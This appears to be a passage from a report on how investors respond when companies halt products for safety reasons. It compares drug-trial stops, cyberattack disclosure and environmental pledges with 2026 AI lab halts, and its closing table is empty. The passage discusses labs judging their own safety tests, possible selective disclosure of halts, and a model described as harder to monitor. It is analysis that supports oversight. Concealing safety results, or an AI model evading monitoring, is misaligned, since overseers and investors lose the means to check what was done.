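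Large companies can also suffer when they abandon the drug investors were counting on. In December 2006 Pfizer halted its trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million. It had hoped torcetrapib would replace Lipitor, its best-selling product, whose patent was running out. Two days before the halt, Pfizer's chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib could be one of the most important new drugs of the era. A business-school case listed by Kendall Hunt covers the drug's failure.

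The trial's monitoring board then reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the group that did not receive it. Each group had roughly 7,500 patients. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that wide would have occurred by chance less than one time in a hundred. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug. On the next trading day, its shares fell by about 11%, reducing its market value by more than $20 billion.

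There was little doubt that Pfizer had stopped for the reason it gave, because it did not want to lose its most promising product and people outside the company had counted the deaths. Investors believed the explanation and sold the shares because of it. The costly-halt model predicts this reaction when nobody knew beforehand that the product was dangerous.

A lab can often reuse work from a cancelled model in its successor, but Pfizer could not do this with torcetrapib. The fall in Pfizer's share price is therefore a guide to the effect of abandoning a whole line of models, and it overstates the likely effect of cancelling one version.

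### The vaccine pauses of 2020

Most of the labs' halts in 2026 were temporary, so a paused trial is often a better comparison than an abandoned drug. Two companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials in autumn 2020, each because a volunteer had fallen ill and nobody yet knew whether the vaccine was responsible.

| Company and trial | Paused | Resumed | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, United Kingdom | 6 September | 12 September | 6 days |
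| AstraZeneca, United States | 6 September | 23 October | 47 days |
| Johnson & Johnson | 12 October | 23 October (announced) | 11 days |

AstraZeneca's pause became public on 8 September. Its American-traded shares fell more than 8% after the market closed, then recovered most of the loss the next day. At first, investors knew only that the trial had stopped. They soon learned that pauses are routine in large trials because some volunteers will fall ill by coincidence, and AstraZeneca stressed that it was following standard procedure.

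Johnson & Johnson's shares closed 2.3% lower the day after it announced the pause. The American market fell about 0.6% that day, so the abnormal return was about −1.7% if the shares normally moved in line with the market. That morning the company also published better quarterly results than analysts expected, which may have hidden part of the reaction to the pause.

Both companies had promised to sell their vaccines without profit during the pandemic, so a short delay cost shareholders little in direct earnings. The small reactions are therefore weak evidence that investors would tolerate a pause in a product they expected to be lucrative.

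AstraZeneca's American trial stayed closed almost eight times as long as its British one, even though the vaccine and the illness were the same, because the FDA took longer than its British counterpart to let it restart. The company chose to pause, but it needed regulators' approval to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic made both decisions themselves in 2026. Anyone who doubts that a lab's safeguards improved during a pause can rely only on the lab's judgement, whereas AstraZeneca's volunteers knew that a regulator had also reviewed the evidence.

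AstraZeneca had briefly paused the trial once before, in July, after another volunteer fell ill, but the public only heard about it in September. Anthropic's unannounced halts in 2026 look similar to an investor. The difference is that the vaccine trial's overseers had known about the July pause all along.

### Why people can believe a stopped trial

The way large trials are run helps make a drug company's explanation credible. A large trial usually has a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company. Patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo, and normally neither does the company. The board can see each group's results during the trial. It recommends whether to continue, and the company usually follows its advice.

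This secrecy makes it hard for a drug maker to pass off a disappointing product as a dangerous one, because the company cannot see whether its drug is working. An AI lab sees all its own test results as they arrive. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the people who knew about its safety problems could also have known how well it would have sold.

Many trials also have stopping rules, which researchers write down before they see any results. Researchers need these rules because each extra check of the data makes a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect, one check against the usual threshold, a z-score of 1.96, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five checks as the data build up, the chance of at least one rises to about 14%.

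One common solution is to demand much stronger evidence early. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with five checks, the threshold is about 4.56 at the first check and falls to 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Researchers mostly use such strict thresholds to decide that a drug works. Boards often act on weaker evidence of harm and can depart from the rule if, for example, a few deaths look especially suspicious.

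A lab that tests a model repeatedly can continue until it finds an alarming result that justifies a halt, or until the model passes and the lab can release it. A rule that fixed the tests, the number of attempts and the threshold in advance would remove much of this freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly does this, because it defined the "Critical" level of hacking ability before Astra reached it. But OpenAI wrote the framework, judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the rules.

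The third arrangement is a regulator with access to the data. Companies have to report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA, which can also stop a trial by imposing a "clinical hold." The agency normally keeps data on unapproved drugs confidential, so investors still depend on the company's announcement. But a company that lies about why it stopped a trial knows that officials have evidence against it, and risks prosecution for misleading shareholders.

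The monitoring board probably does the most to make a particular stop believable, because its members know whether the danger is real and do not profit from the answer. A stopping rule is much less convincing unless someone independent judges whether the results have met it. The regulator matters most at the restart, when the company has the strongest reason to decide the problem is over.

Even a good monitoring board cannot show that a company acted as early as it should have. In 2004, Merck's monitoring board gave outsiders good reason to believe that Vioxx was dangerous, but it had no say over what the company had done with the results from 2000. METR's reviews of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar limit, since judging the halts would also require the labs' records of what staff knew beforehand and what they changed before training resumed.

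## When do investors discount safety disclosures and voluntary restraint?

Merck's early evidence about Vioxx eventually came out, but a company often has a good chance of keeping a safety problem secret. Investors therefore must decide how to weigh a company's disclosures, its silence, and any profit it gives up voluntarily. Studies of cyberattacks and pollution pledges suggest that investors tend to ignore vague promises and believe specific ones, but that they often sell a company's shares when they believe it.

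### Why silence should be bad news but often isn't

In 1981 the economist Sanford Grossman explained why a company might gain nothing by hiding bad news. Suppose five companies have each tested a product, and the results make them worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. If all five keep quiet, investors value each at the average, 80. The two best companies gain by publishing their results, which lowers the average for the remaining three to 70. The company worth 80 then publishes, and so does the one worth 70. Only the worst company stays silent, so investors can infer that it is worth 60. Economists call this process unravelling.

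Unravelling depends on investors assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) note in *Greenwash* that it can fail if disclosure is costly or if outsiders are unsure whether the company has any information to disclose. Both problems arise with cyberattacks, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically and investors can't discover most attacks for themselves.

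A hypothetical example shows how a company can hide an attack in these conditions. Of 100 similar companies, 20 have secretly been attacked, ten losing 1% of their value and ten losing 10%. If the badly hit companies stay silent, investors cannot distinguish them from the 80 that escaped, so they mark down all 90 silent companies by the average loss, about 1.1%. A company with a minor attack does slightly better by disclosing it and losing 1%, but a badly hit company saves almost 9% of its value by staying silent. If only two companies had been attacked, one mildly and one badly, silence would cost each about 0.1%, and both would stay silent.

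Amir, Levi and Livne found a similar pattern in real cyber-attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015 (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared attacks that companies disclosed immediately with those that companies kept quiet about until outsiders discovered them.

| Average change in share value | Three days | One month |
|---|---|---|
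| Company disclosed the attack | −0.3% | −0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered a withheld attack | −1.5% | −3.56% |

The losses were about five times as large for withheld attacks, but those attacks were also more severe on a separate index based on the kind and number of records stolen and the source of the breach, so the whole gap can't be attributed to concealment. Some of it may still be a penalty for concealment, because investors who catch a company hiding one problem may suspect others.

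Amir and colleagues used the two sets of losses to estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance one has happened. Companies that stayed silent had fewer analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. Managers have less to gain from waiting if they expect someone to find out or sue.

A company that suffers a severe attack can easily lose less by hiding it than by disclosing it. Suppose an attack would cost a company 3% of its value if it disclosed the attack and 3.56% if outsiders found out first. Hiding the attack would cost shareholders less on average unless the chance of discovery were above 84%. Studies of market reactions cannot measure how often companies succeed in hiding attacks, because they miss every attack that stays hidden.

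Outsiders rarely know whether a frontier lab's tests have revealed a danger, so they can't infer much from its silence. Silence is more informative if the lab publishes results from the same tests for every model, because outsiders would notice a missing result.

### Pledges to pollute less

Like a halt, a voluntary pledge to cut pollution commits a company to a cost that no law requires, largely for other people's benefit. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) compares two American programmes. Members of Climate Leaders, an Environmental Protection Agency programme, measured their greenhouse gas emissions, set a target for cutting them over five to ten years, and reported their progress annually. Companies that joined Ceres, a network of environmental groups, endorsed ten general principles.

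Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied 117 announcements from 1993 to 2008, after discarding 78 that coincided with other important news. Shares fell 1.0% on average when a company joined Climate Leaders and another 1.1% when it announced a specific target. Joining Ceres had no detectable effect.

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that investors could not tell what the Ceres principles would cost, but that a numerical target made the cost clearer. The evidence for this contrast is limited because the sample includes only 20 Ceres announcements. If a typical company's unexplained return over three days has a standard deviation of 3%, a study of 20 announcements has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true fall of 1%.

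Shares of fast-growing companies fell more after a climate pledge than those of slower-growing companies. Growth may make an emissions target harder to meet, or investors may suspect that a company spending money to cut emissions has run out of more profitable projects. A similar suspicion about a frontier lab that halts a model could hurt its valuation, since much of its value depends on models it has yet to build.

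Shares also fell further at companies whose rules gave shareholders little power. These companies were more likely to join, as were those facing more shareholder resolutions on climate change. Investors may therefore have been reacting partly to evidence that managers would put activists' wishes, or their own, ahead of profit.

Other research finds that voluntary emission cuts lower share prices. Jacobs, Singhal and Subramanian, in *How Does the Stock Market React to Announcements of Environmental Initiatives?*, report that most green announcements have no significant effect, but emission cuts do. Dixon (2010), in *Corporate environmentalism can both help, hurt stock performance*, gives figures from that study, which covered 780 announcements between 2004 and 2006. Over two days, shares fell 0.95% after a company announced voluntary emission cuts. They rose 0.46% after large gifts to environmental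 causes and 0.77% after a company earned ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management.

A gift has a known, limited cost, and a certificate means an outside body has already inspected the company. But an emission cut may commit the company to years of spending, with no known total. Investors also responded better to achievements than to intentions, perhaps because they could see what the company had already paid and gained.

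Jacobs and colleagues advise companies to give a sound economic reason for an environmental initiative. Such a reason may reassure shareholders, but it weakens the initiative as evidence of restraint, because a company that expects to profit from cutting emissions would cut them whether or not it cared about the environment. A lab that explains a halt as good business faces the same trade-off.

### Believed and marked down

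If a company's share price falls after a pledge, investors may believe the company and dislike the cost, or they may doubt its sincerity and resent the publicity. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used a language model to search news headlines from 2006 to 2023 and found 2,417 announcements of emissions targets, enough to test these explanations. Shares fell by an average of 0.235% over five days.

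Jiang, Kim and Lu judged a company's credibility by whether an outside auditor had checked its emissions figures, how long it had published them, and how highly a rating service scored its environmental record. Shares of more credible companies fell further, and companies whose shares fell further later made larger cuts in emissions relative to their size. Investors could apparently tell fairly well which companies meant what they said, and they sold those companies' shares.

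The study suggests two reasons why companies make such pledges anyway. When the American financial regulator moved towards compulsory climate disclosure, share prices generally fell, but they fell less for companies that already had targets. A pledge may therefore benefit a company only when regulation arrives. Some companies also tie executives' pay to environmental results. Among companies whose shares had fallen after a pledge, only those with such pay schemes made significant emissions cuts, so a pledge that shareholders dislike may need someone inside the company with a personal reason to keep it.

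Some studies find losses, but *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns*, by Schnabel, Heidari and colleagues, found an average gain of 0.65% over five days, worth about $490 million per company. It examined 188 announcements by listed American companies between 2018 and 2024. Companies with more emissions to eliminate gained more, as did those whose news coverage stressed the effect on the business.

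The two samples overlap in time, so changing attitudes to climate change cannot fully explain why the studies disagree. Differences between the companies sampled may explain part of it. Schnabel and colleagues' figures imply that the average company in their sample was worth about $75 billion, and large companies are more likely than small ones to set targets, which makes their announcements easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues found almost no reaction (−0.078%) to the half of announcements that were most predictable from company size and other characteristics, compared with −0.331% for the rest. This would explain why a sample of large companies showed no loss, but not why it showed a gain. Jiang and colleagues' sample is much larger, but the average reaction in both studies is small enough that a different choice of companies might reverse it.

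### Good deeds that repair earlier harm

A company's past conduct affects how investors respond when it does something good. *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015) examined 2,116 news events from 2001 to 2007 that affected a company's workers, customers, neighbours or the environment. The events came from KLD, a firm that rated companies on social conduct. Bad news lowered share prices by an average of 0.88% over 11 days, while good news did not raise them. With good news, shares fell by an average of 0.47% over 21 days, a fall only marginally distinguishable from chance.

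Companies differed widely around that average. After good environmental news, shares fell by about 2.5% over 21 days at companies with no recorded environmental problems, but rose by about 1.1% at companies with at least one. Krüger argues that fixing a known problem reduces future costs, while unprompted generosity suggests that managers are spending shareholders' money to improve their own reputations. Consistent with this, reactions to good news were worse at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers have more freedom to spend.

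To raise a company's value, an improvement had to address the kind of harm the company had done. A company with a poor environmental record gained from good environmental news, but cleaning up its factories did little to offset a bad record with its workers. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn cite a similar finding that less polluting companies lost value when they announced ISO 14001 certification.

The good news in Krüger's study includes awards and favourable rankings as well as costly acts, so the study is an imperfect guide to how investors treat restraint. Companies with environmental problems are also likely to be in dirty industries, where improvements may save more on fuel, fines and lawsuits. Even so, the result fits the signalling model's prediction that investors are most likely to welcome a halt after a public accident. If a lab pauses without such an incident, shareholders may think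 it is giving money away.

### CVS stops selling tobacco

On 5 February 2014 CVS Caremark, the second-largest American drugstore chain, said it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 shops by 1 October. Felberbaum (2014), in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*, reports that the company expected to lose about $2 billion in annual revenue, or about 1.6% of its 2012 total. Tobacco accounted for $1.5 billion of that, and the rest came from other things smokers bought on the same visits.

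CVS shares fell 55 cents (0.8%) to $65.56 before the market opened. According to Chain Store Age's *No butts about it CVS exits tobacco category*, CVS estimated that ending tobacco sales would reduce annual profit by about 17 cents a share, but it left its profit forecasts unchanged. If investors had expected to lose that profit permanently, and had valued each dollar of annual profit at $15 (a hypothetical figure), the share price would have fallen by $2.55, or nearly 4%. They probably expected CVS to recover most of the profit elsewhere, though a premarket price is weak evidence of what investors as a whole thought.

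Later prices are even weaker evidence of how investors judged the decision. Frizell (2014), in *No Dip for CVS Following Tobacco Announcement*, reports that the shares had risen 2.3% by 11 February, but CVS published strong quarterly earnings that day. Revenue for 2014 rose 9.9% to a record $139.4 billion, and Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco* says growth in pharmacy services made up for the lost tobacco sales. CVS had sold tobacco for about eight months of that year, so the 2014 figure reflects only part of the cost of stopping.

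CVS had a commercial reason to stop selling cigarettes. It wanted to work more closely with hospitals and doctors, and its chief medical officer said that having cigarettes on the shelves had made some of those conversations awkward. Its decision to give up $2 billion in annual sales was therefore weaker evidence of conscience than it appears.

Any customer could see that CVS had stopped selling cigarettes. Fortune's *CVS stakes its claim in the healthcare market with new name change* (2014) reports that the company cleared them from its shelves about a month early and renamed itself CVS Health. Selling cigarettes again under that name would have been embarrassing, which made the decision harder to reverse. Outsiders have no comparable way to check that a lab has paused training, and the lab usually gives up something closer to its main business than tobacco was to CVS.

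### Telling only the good half

CVS's customers could see everything it had done, but companies often disclose only what flatters them. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. Their examples include Royal Caribbean, which advertised advanced wastewater treatment that it had installed on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. They also describe a government programme in which American electricity companies reported cutting their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003. The companies could choose to report only their successful projects, and their total emissions rose, while emissions fell at companies that had not joined.

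Lyon and Maxwell modeled how companies respond when activists try to expose selective disclosure. A company has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and its manager may or may not learn each result. The manager can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If the manager reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, activists investigate. If they prove that the manager hid a failure, they punish the company, for example with a boycott.

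The table below shows what a company is worth to investors, after expected punishment, when its manager knows of one success and one failure, given how investors expect such a company to behave. Each success is worth 10 and each failure 0, the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result, and a company that discloses the success but hides the failure loses an average of 3 through punishment. These inputs are invented, and the values in the table follow from Lyon and Maxwell's equations.

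| Chance that each activity succeeds | Disclose both results | Disclose only the success | Disclose nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 1.1 | Both results |
| 50% | 10 | 10.3 | 6.7 | Only the success |
| 95% | 10 | 16.5 | 17.5 | Nothing |

A company with a poor reputation discloses both of its activities, because investors would assume that any activity it left out had failed. A company with an excellent reputation discloses neither, because investors assume that both probably succeeded and confirming one would gain it little. A company with a middling reputation has the most to gain from disclosing one activity and leaving out the other.

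Without any punishment, all three companies would disclose only the success. If the expected punishment rose to 10 or more, none of them would do this. The middle company would disclose both results, and the best one would disclose nothing. The threat of exposure therefore makes some companies more honest and others quieter. In Grossman's argument, silence identifies the worst company, but here a silent company may have an excellent record and fear being accused of hypocrisy. Lyon and Maxwell point out that activists denounced BP, which publicised its efforts on climate change, but gave less attention to Exxon, which publicly doubted climate change.

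They favour better internal monitoring as the remedy, because outsiders are less willing to excuse silence when they know that a manager has the results. In the model, when the punishment is very heavy, any company whose chance of success is below 1 ÷ (2 − θ) discloses fully, where θ is the chance that the manager knows each result. Raising θ from 50% to 90% lifts that cutoff from 67% to 91%, which leaves far fewer companies silent.

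The model treats activists' behaviour as fixed, although real campaigners choose their targets and can make mistakes. Its basic prediction about scrutiny has some support. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), a research summary, identifies scrutiny by civil society as a key influence on whether companies disclose selectively.

A lab could greenwash by publicising a halt without mentioning the training that continued. If a lab reports a setback alongside an improvement, critics have less to expose. OpenAI did this when it said that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor.

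### Is a good reputation insurance or a liability?

Even if investors rarely reward good conduct when it happens, companies might benefit from it later, when something goes wrong. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) and Minor and Morgan (2011) argue that good conduct works like insurance. People who think well of a company are more likely to treat a failure as an accident than as a sign of bad character, so they punish it less. On this view, researchers can learn little about the value of a good reputation from a year without a scandal.

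Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found that American car recalls did more damage to carmakers with good reputations. Buyers expect more from a carmaker known for quality, so a defect disappoints them more. A recall by a carmaker with a poor reputation mostly confirms what buyers already believed.

Krüger offers only limited support for the insurance view. He tested whether companies with a recorded strength in an area, such as employee relations or the environment, lost less when bad news arrived in that area. In six such tests, only a strong record with local communities made a significant difference, and one significant result in six could easily be due to chance. Bad news about products also did less damage to companies with good community relations, which fits the idea that goodwill in one area can protect a company in another.

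Krüger also found that a good reputation can hurt a company when bad social news arrives. Companies with high credit ratings lost more, perhaps because the news contradicted investors' confidence in them. A credit rating measures financial strength rather than good conduct, but the mechanism resembles the disappointment that Rhee and Haunschild describe.

The two views are compatible if the effect depends on what the company is known for. General goodwill may soften the reaction to a failure that looks accidental, while a reputation for a particular quality may make a failure of that quality more damaging. The earlier finding that loyal customers soften the reaction to minor car defects but worsen it for severe ones supports this. A lab known for safety would then have some protection in a dispute over prices or copyright, but little after a serious safety failure.

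### Conditions for belief and discount

Investors can believe a company and still sell its shares, so the table shows separately whether they appear to have believed the company and how its value changed. All the entries are findings from data except Lyon and Maxwell's, which is a prediction from their model.

| Condition | Belief or discount | Effect on value | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors have little reason to suspect a problem | They read little into silence | Small until someone discovers the problem | Amir and colleagues |
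| The pledge is general | Probably discounted | None detected | Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn |
| The pledge has a numerical target | Believed | Falls | Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn |
| The company has a checked and lengthy record | Believed, and later conduct bears this out | Falls further | Jiang and colleagues |
| The company reports an achievement, not an intention | Probably believed more | More favourable | Jacobs and colleagues |
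| The good deed addresses a known problem | Believed to be useful | Rises | Krüger |
| The good deed addresses no known problem | Motive discounted | Falls | Krüger |
| Activists are likely to expose omissions | Good news on its own becomes more believable | Depends on the company's reputation | Lyon and Maxwell |
| A failure contradicts the company's reputation | Past reputation gives no protection | Falls further | Rhee and Haunschild |

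## How did investors react when AI labs halted models?

For most of the halts in 2026, the lab had no publicly traded shares. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November, so investors could react to only one halt, the postponement of 30 November, by trading a lab's own shares. For the others, researchers have to use proxy shares, the prices of private share sales, or prediction markets.

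### Substitutes for a lab's share price

SoftBank's stock is the closest thing to a listed OpenAI share. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), and borrowed heavily to pay for the stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, reports that SoftBank was due to have invested close to $65 billion in OpenAI by October and had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans that year. This debt magnifies the effect of OpenAI's fortunes on SoftBank's shares, but it also makes the shares sensitive to interest rates and banks' willingness to lend.

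Oracle and CoreWeave supply OpenAI with computing power. Star-Telegram's *One OpenAI report just gut-punched the entire AI trade* (2026) puts Oracle's five-year agreement at $300 billion, and The Star's *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns* (2026) puts one CoreWeave contract at $11.9 billion. Both suppliers depend on OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. A lab that pauses training usually still owes rent on its computers, so a halt could cost OpenAI a lot of money before it cost Oracle any.

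Nvidia and Microsoft are weaker proxies for OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and may lose little if customers move from OpenAI to a rival. Its shares can fall on good news. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explains in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) that traders sell Nvidia to raise money for shares such as CoreWeave. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but it spends huge sums on data centres and could save money if AI development slowed. Alphabet is close to a bet against OpenAI. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described investors selling shares in companies tied to OpenAI as their confidence in Alphabet grew.

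Private sales of a lab's own shares avoid the problem of dilution, but they are rare, and negotiations may take weeks. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, writes that OpenAI cut its funding-round target from $30 billion to $20 billion and is believed to have trimmed the valuation it sought to $1.25 trillion. Slow sales, falling AI shares and the halts could all have contributed, and a price that took weeks to settle doesn't show how much each one did.

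Prediction markets let people bet on events, such as whether OpenAI will release a certain model by a certain date. They can show within minutes how much a halt changed the odds. They do not show how much investors think the delay will cost, and a few bets can move the price in a small market.

### Google's Gemini pause, February 2024

Investors' reaction to one earlier pause can be measured without a proxy, because Google's parent, Alphabet, was already listed. In February 2024 users found that Google's chatbot, Gemini, was drawing historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On Thursday 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

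Alphabet's shares held roughly steady on the day of the pause and the day after, then fell sharply on Monday 26 February. Over the weekend, critics had circulated other embarrassing answers from Gemini. If the pause had alarmed investors, most of the fall should have come by Friday. Lost sales cannot explain the fall either, since pictures of people brought in almost nothing compared with Google's search advertising. The fault probably made investors doubt Google's ability to compete in AI, although a single day's fall is weak evidence for any explanation.

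The case is also a limited guide to the halts of 2026, because Gemini's pictures were embarrassing rather than dangerous, everyone could see the fault, and Google switched off only one feature while the rest of the product stayed on sale.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

There is no reliable figure for how the share prices of SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft or Nvidia moved in response to OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 28 September. This does not mean investors ignored the announcements. Even exact closing prices would be hard to interpret because of the announcements' timing and other events at the time.

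OpenAI announced on a Friday that it was slowing Astra, and The Straits Times reported the news on Saturday in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The first full day of trading after the announcement was Monday 10 August, when prices also reflected other news from the weekend.

The timing was more awkward on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) appeared at 2:23 p.m. in New York, about an hour and a half before the market closed. It was the middle of the night in Tokyo, so investors there couldn't trade SoftBank shares on the news until the market opened on 19 August.

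The Wall Street Journal also reported OpenAI's poor second-quarter results on 18 August. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, with wider losses. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported growth of more than 50%, to $11.6 billion, and a small operating profit. If SoftBank's shares fell on 19 August, the results would explain the fall at least as well as the pause. If they did not fall, OpenAI's agreement on 17 August to lease a large data-centre campus from SoftBank's energy company might have offset the bad news.

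News of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation came at about 6 pm New York time on 28 September, after the market there had closed and about two hours before Tokyo opened on the 29th. SoftBank was therefore the first of the proxies to trade after the news. By the time New York opened, the story was widely available, including in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House meeting and OpenAI's developer conference also took place that Tuesday.

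Nvidia's share price did not suffer a lasting collapse after the cancellation. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) dates the company's all-time high to 6 October, six trading days later. The shares may have dipped on the 29th and recovered, or other good news may have hidden some damage, but investors clearly did not conclude that demand for chips was about to disappear.

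The direct cost of a short halt would barely affect any of these share prices. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Deutscher, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. Losing a whole month's revenue, which none of the halts came close to causing, would equal a third of 1% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. A visible fall in SoftBank's shares would therefore have to reflect what investors learned from the halt about OpenAI's technology, its managers or future regulation.

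The effect of Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos in April is hard to isolate for a different reason. The listed companies with most at stake were sellers of security software, since a model that finds and exploits flaws might replace their products or increase demand for protection. There is no reliable figure for their reaction either. Investors had been worrying about the sector for months. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) lists cybersecurity shares among that day's sharpest fallers, on fears of competition from AI. A further fall in April could simply have continued that trend. It would also have been a response to what Mythos could do, and the restriction, if anything, should have softened it.

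### The call to slow down, 14 September

The best evidence of how investors feel about restraint is their reaction to calls for a slowdown, on a day when no lab halted a model. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. On Monday, SoftBank shares fell 11.2% in Tokyo, according to ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026). Stanciuc reports that they were down as much as 13%.

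Japan's Nikkei index lost 0.8% that day. Even if SoftBank normally moves twice as much as the index, the market explains only 1.6 points of its 11.2% fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −9.6%. If we assume that its unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 4%, the test ratio is −2.4, beyond the usual ±1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Something about SoftBank or AI had almost certainly changed over the weekend.

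In New York, investors sold the companies that supply data centres and bought some of the companies that pay for them. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that during the morning Nvidia was down more than 3% and an index of chip companies was down almost 6%, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Luria told her that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. Microsoft and SoftBank both own part of OpenAI but moved in opposite directions on the same news, so a study that averaged the two would have understated the reaction in both.

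Chip stocks recovered part of their losses within hours. AMD was down between 5% and 6% in the morning. It closed down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.3%.

Other news also pushed share prices down. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These could explain a general fall, but they do not explain Microsoft's rise well.

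However, part of the split between the share prices of chip companies and those of their customers came before Amodei's essay. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) links a 7% rise in Meta and an 8% fall in Nvidia to the weekend's statements, but those changes cover a whole week. Before Monday morning, Meta had already gained more than 5% and Nvidia had lost about 5%. Microsoft fits the slowdown explanation better, because its shares were flat over the week and so must have fallen before the essay and risen after it.

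SoftBank also had other troubles. Bloomberg reported its $11.87 billion loan that same Monday, and Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. A German market report, *OpenAI sagt IPO überraschend ab, Softbank taumelt in Tokio* (2026), leads with that news instead of the call for restraint. A listing would have made it easier for SoftBank to sell or borrow against its stake in OpenAI. But Altman also linked the delay to safety, saying that "with safety" in its current state, going public would be ill-advised.

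Analysts disagreed about what investors feared. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar thought SoftBank probably fell because investors feared that regulators might slow AI development, as drug company investors had feared stricter laws after dangerous side effects emerged in the early 1960s. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that other developers would use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Luria doubted that there was a slowdown, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training, and Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping.

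A halt by one lab is more concrete than this call, but it involves only one company. OpenAI had stopped some training in the summer, while rivals kept buying chips. Investors' reaction on 14 September is therefore better evidence of how they would respond to an industry-wide slowdown than of how they responded to any halt in August.

### News that moved the same shares

These shares fell after plainly bad news about OpenAI. Late on 27 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue. The next day SoftBank fell as much as 11%, and Star-Telegram reported losses of more than 4% for Oracle, 3.5% for CoreWeave and 3.3% for Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026) reports a fall of more than 7% for Oracle. Star-Telegram gives a similar figure for Oracle's loss before the market opened, so the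 4% figure is probably more accurate for the full day.

The newspaper reported late on 3 December that OpenAI's sales were behind target again. CoreWeave fell 12% the next day, more than three times its fall in April. Two competitors, Nebius and Iren, each fell 11%, so only about one percentage point of CoreWeave's loss was specific to it. Investors may have taken OpenAI's weak sales as bad news for every company that rents out AI chips, or they may have sold the whole group for other reasons. Nvidia's fall of almost 8% is even harder to interpret, because news had broken that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

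Share-price moves after good news are also hard to interpret. On Tuesday 8 September, CoreWeave rose 15% and SoftBank 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Luria attributed the gains to GPT-6 Astra, which he thought had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. But OpenAI had begun releasing Astra the previous Thursday, so investors could have reacted before the long weekend. The new development on Tuesday was a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declaring that Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability. CoreWeave's shares had also been low for months because of worries about its debt, and depressed shares can jump on modest news.

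The launch also ended a halt, so if investors had feared in August that OpenAI might hold Astra back for months, some of the gain in September would be relief that it had not. In that case, measuring only the days around the first announcement would exaggerate the halt's lasting effect on OpenAI's value.

Shares like these also move a lot without any news about a lab. Couto (2026) reports in *US Stock Market Mixed as Chipmakers Slide* that on 24 August Nvidia fell 2.9% and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 5.8% on general doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Nvidia fell nearly as much that day as it did on 14 September.

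The table sets these days side by side. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Date (2026) | Main news | SoftBank | Oracle | CoreWeave | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
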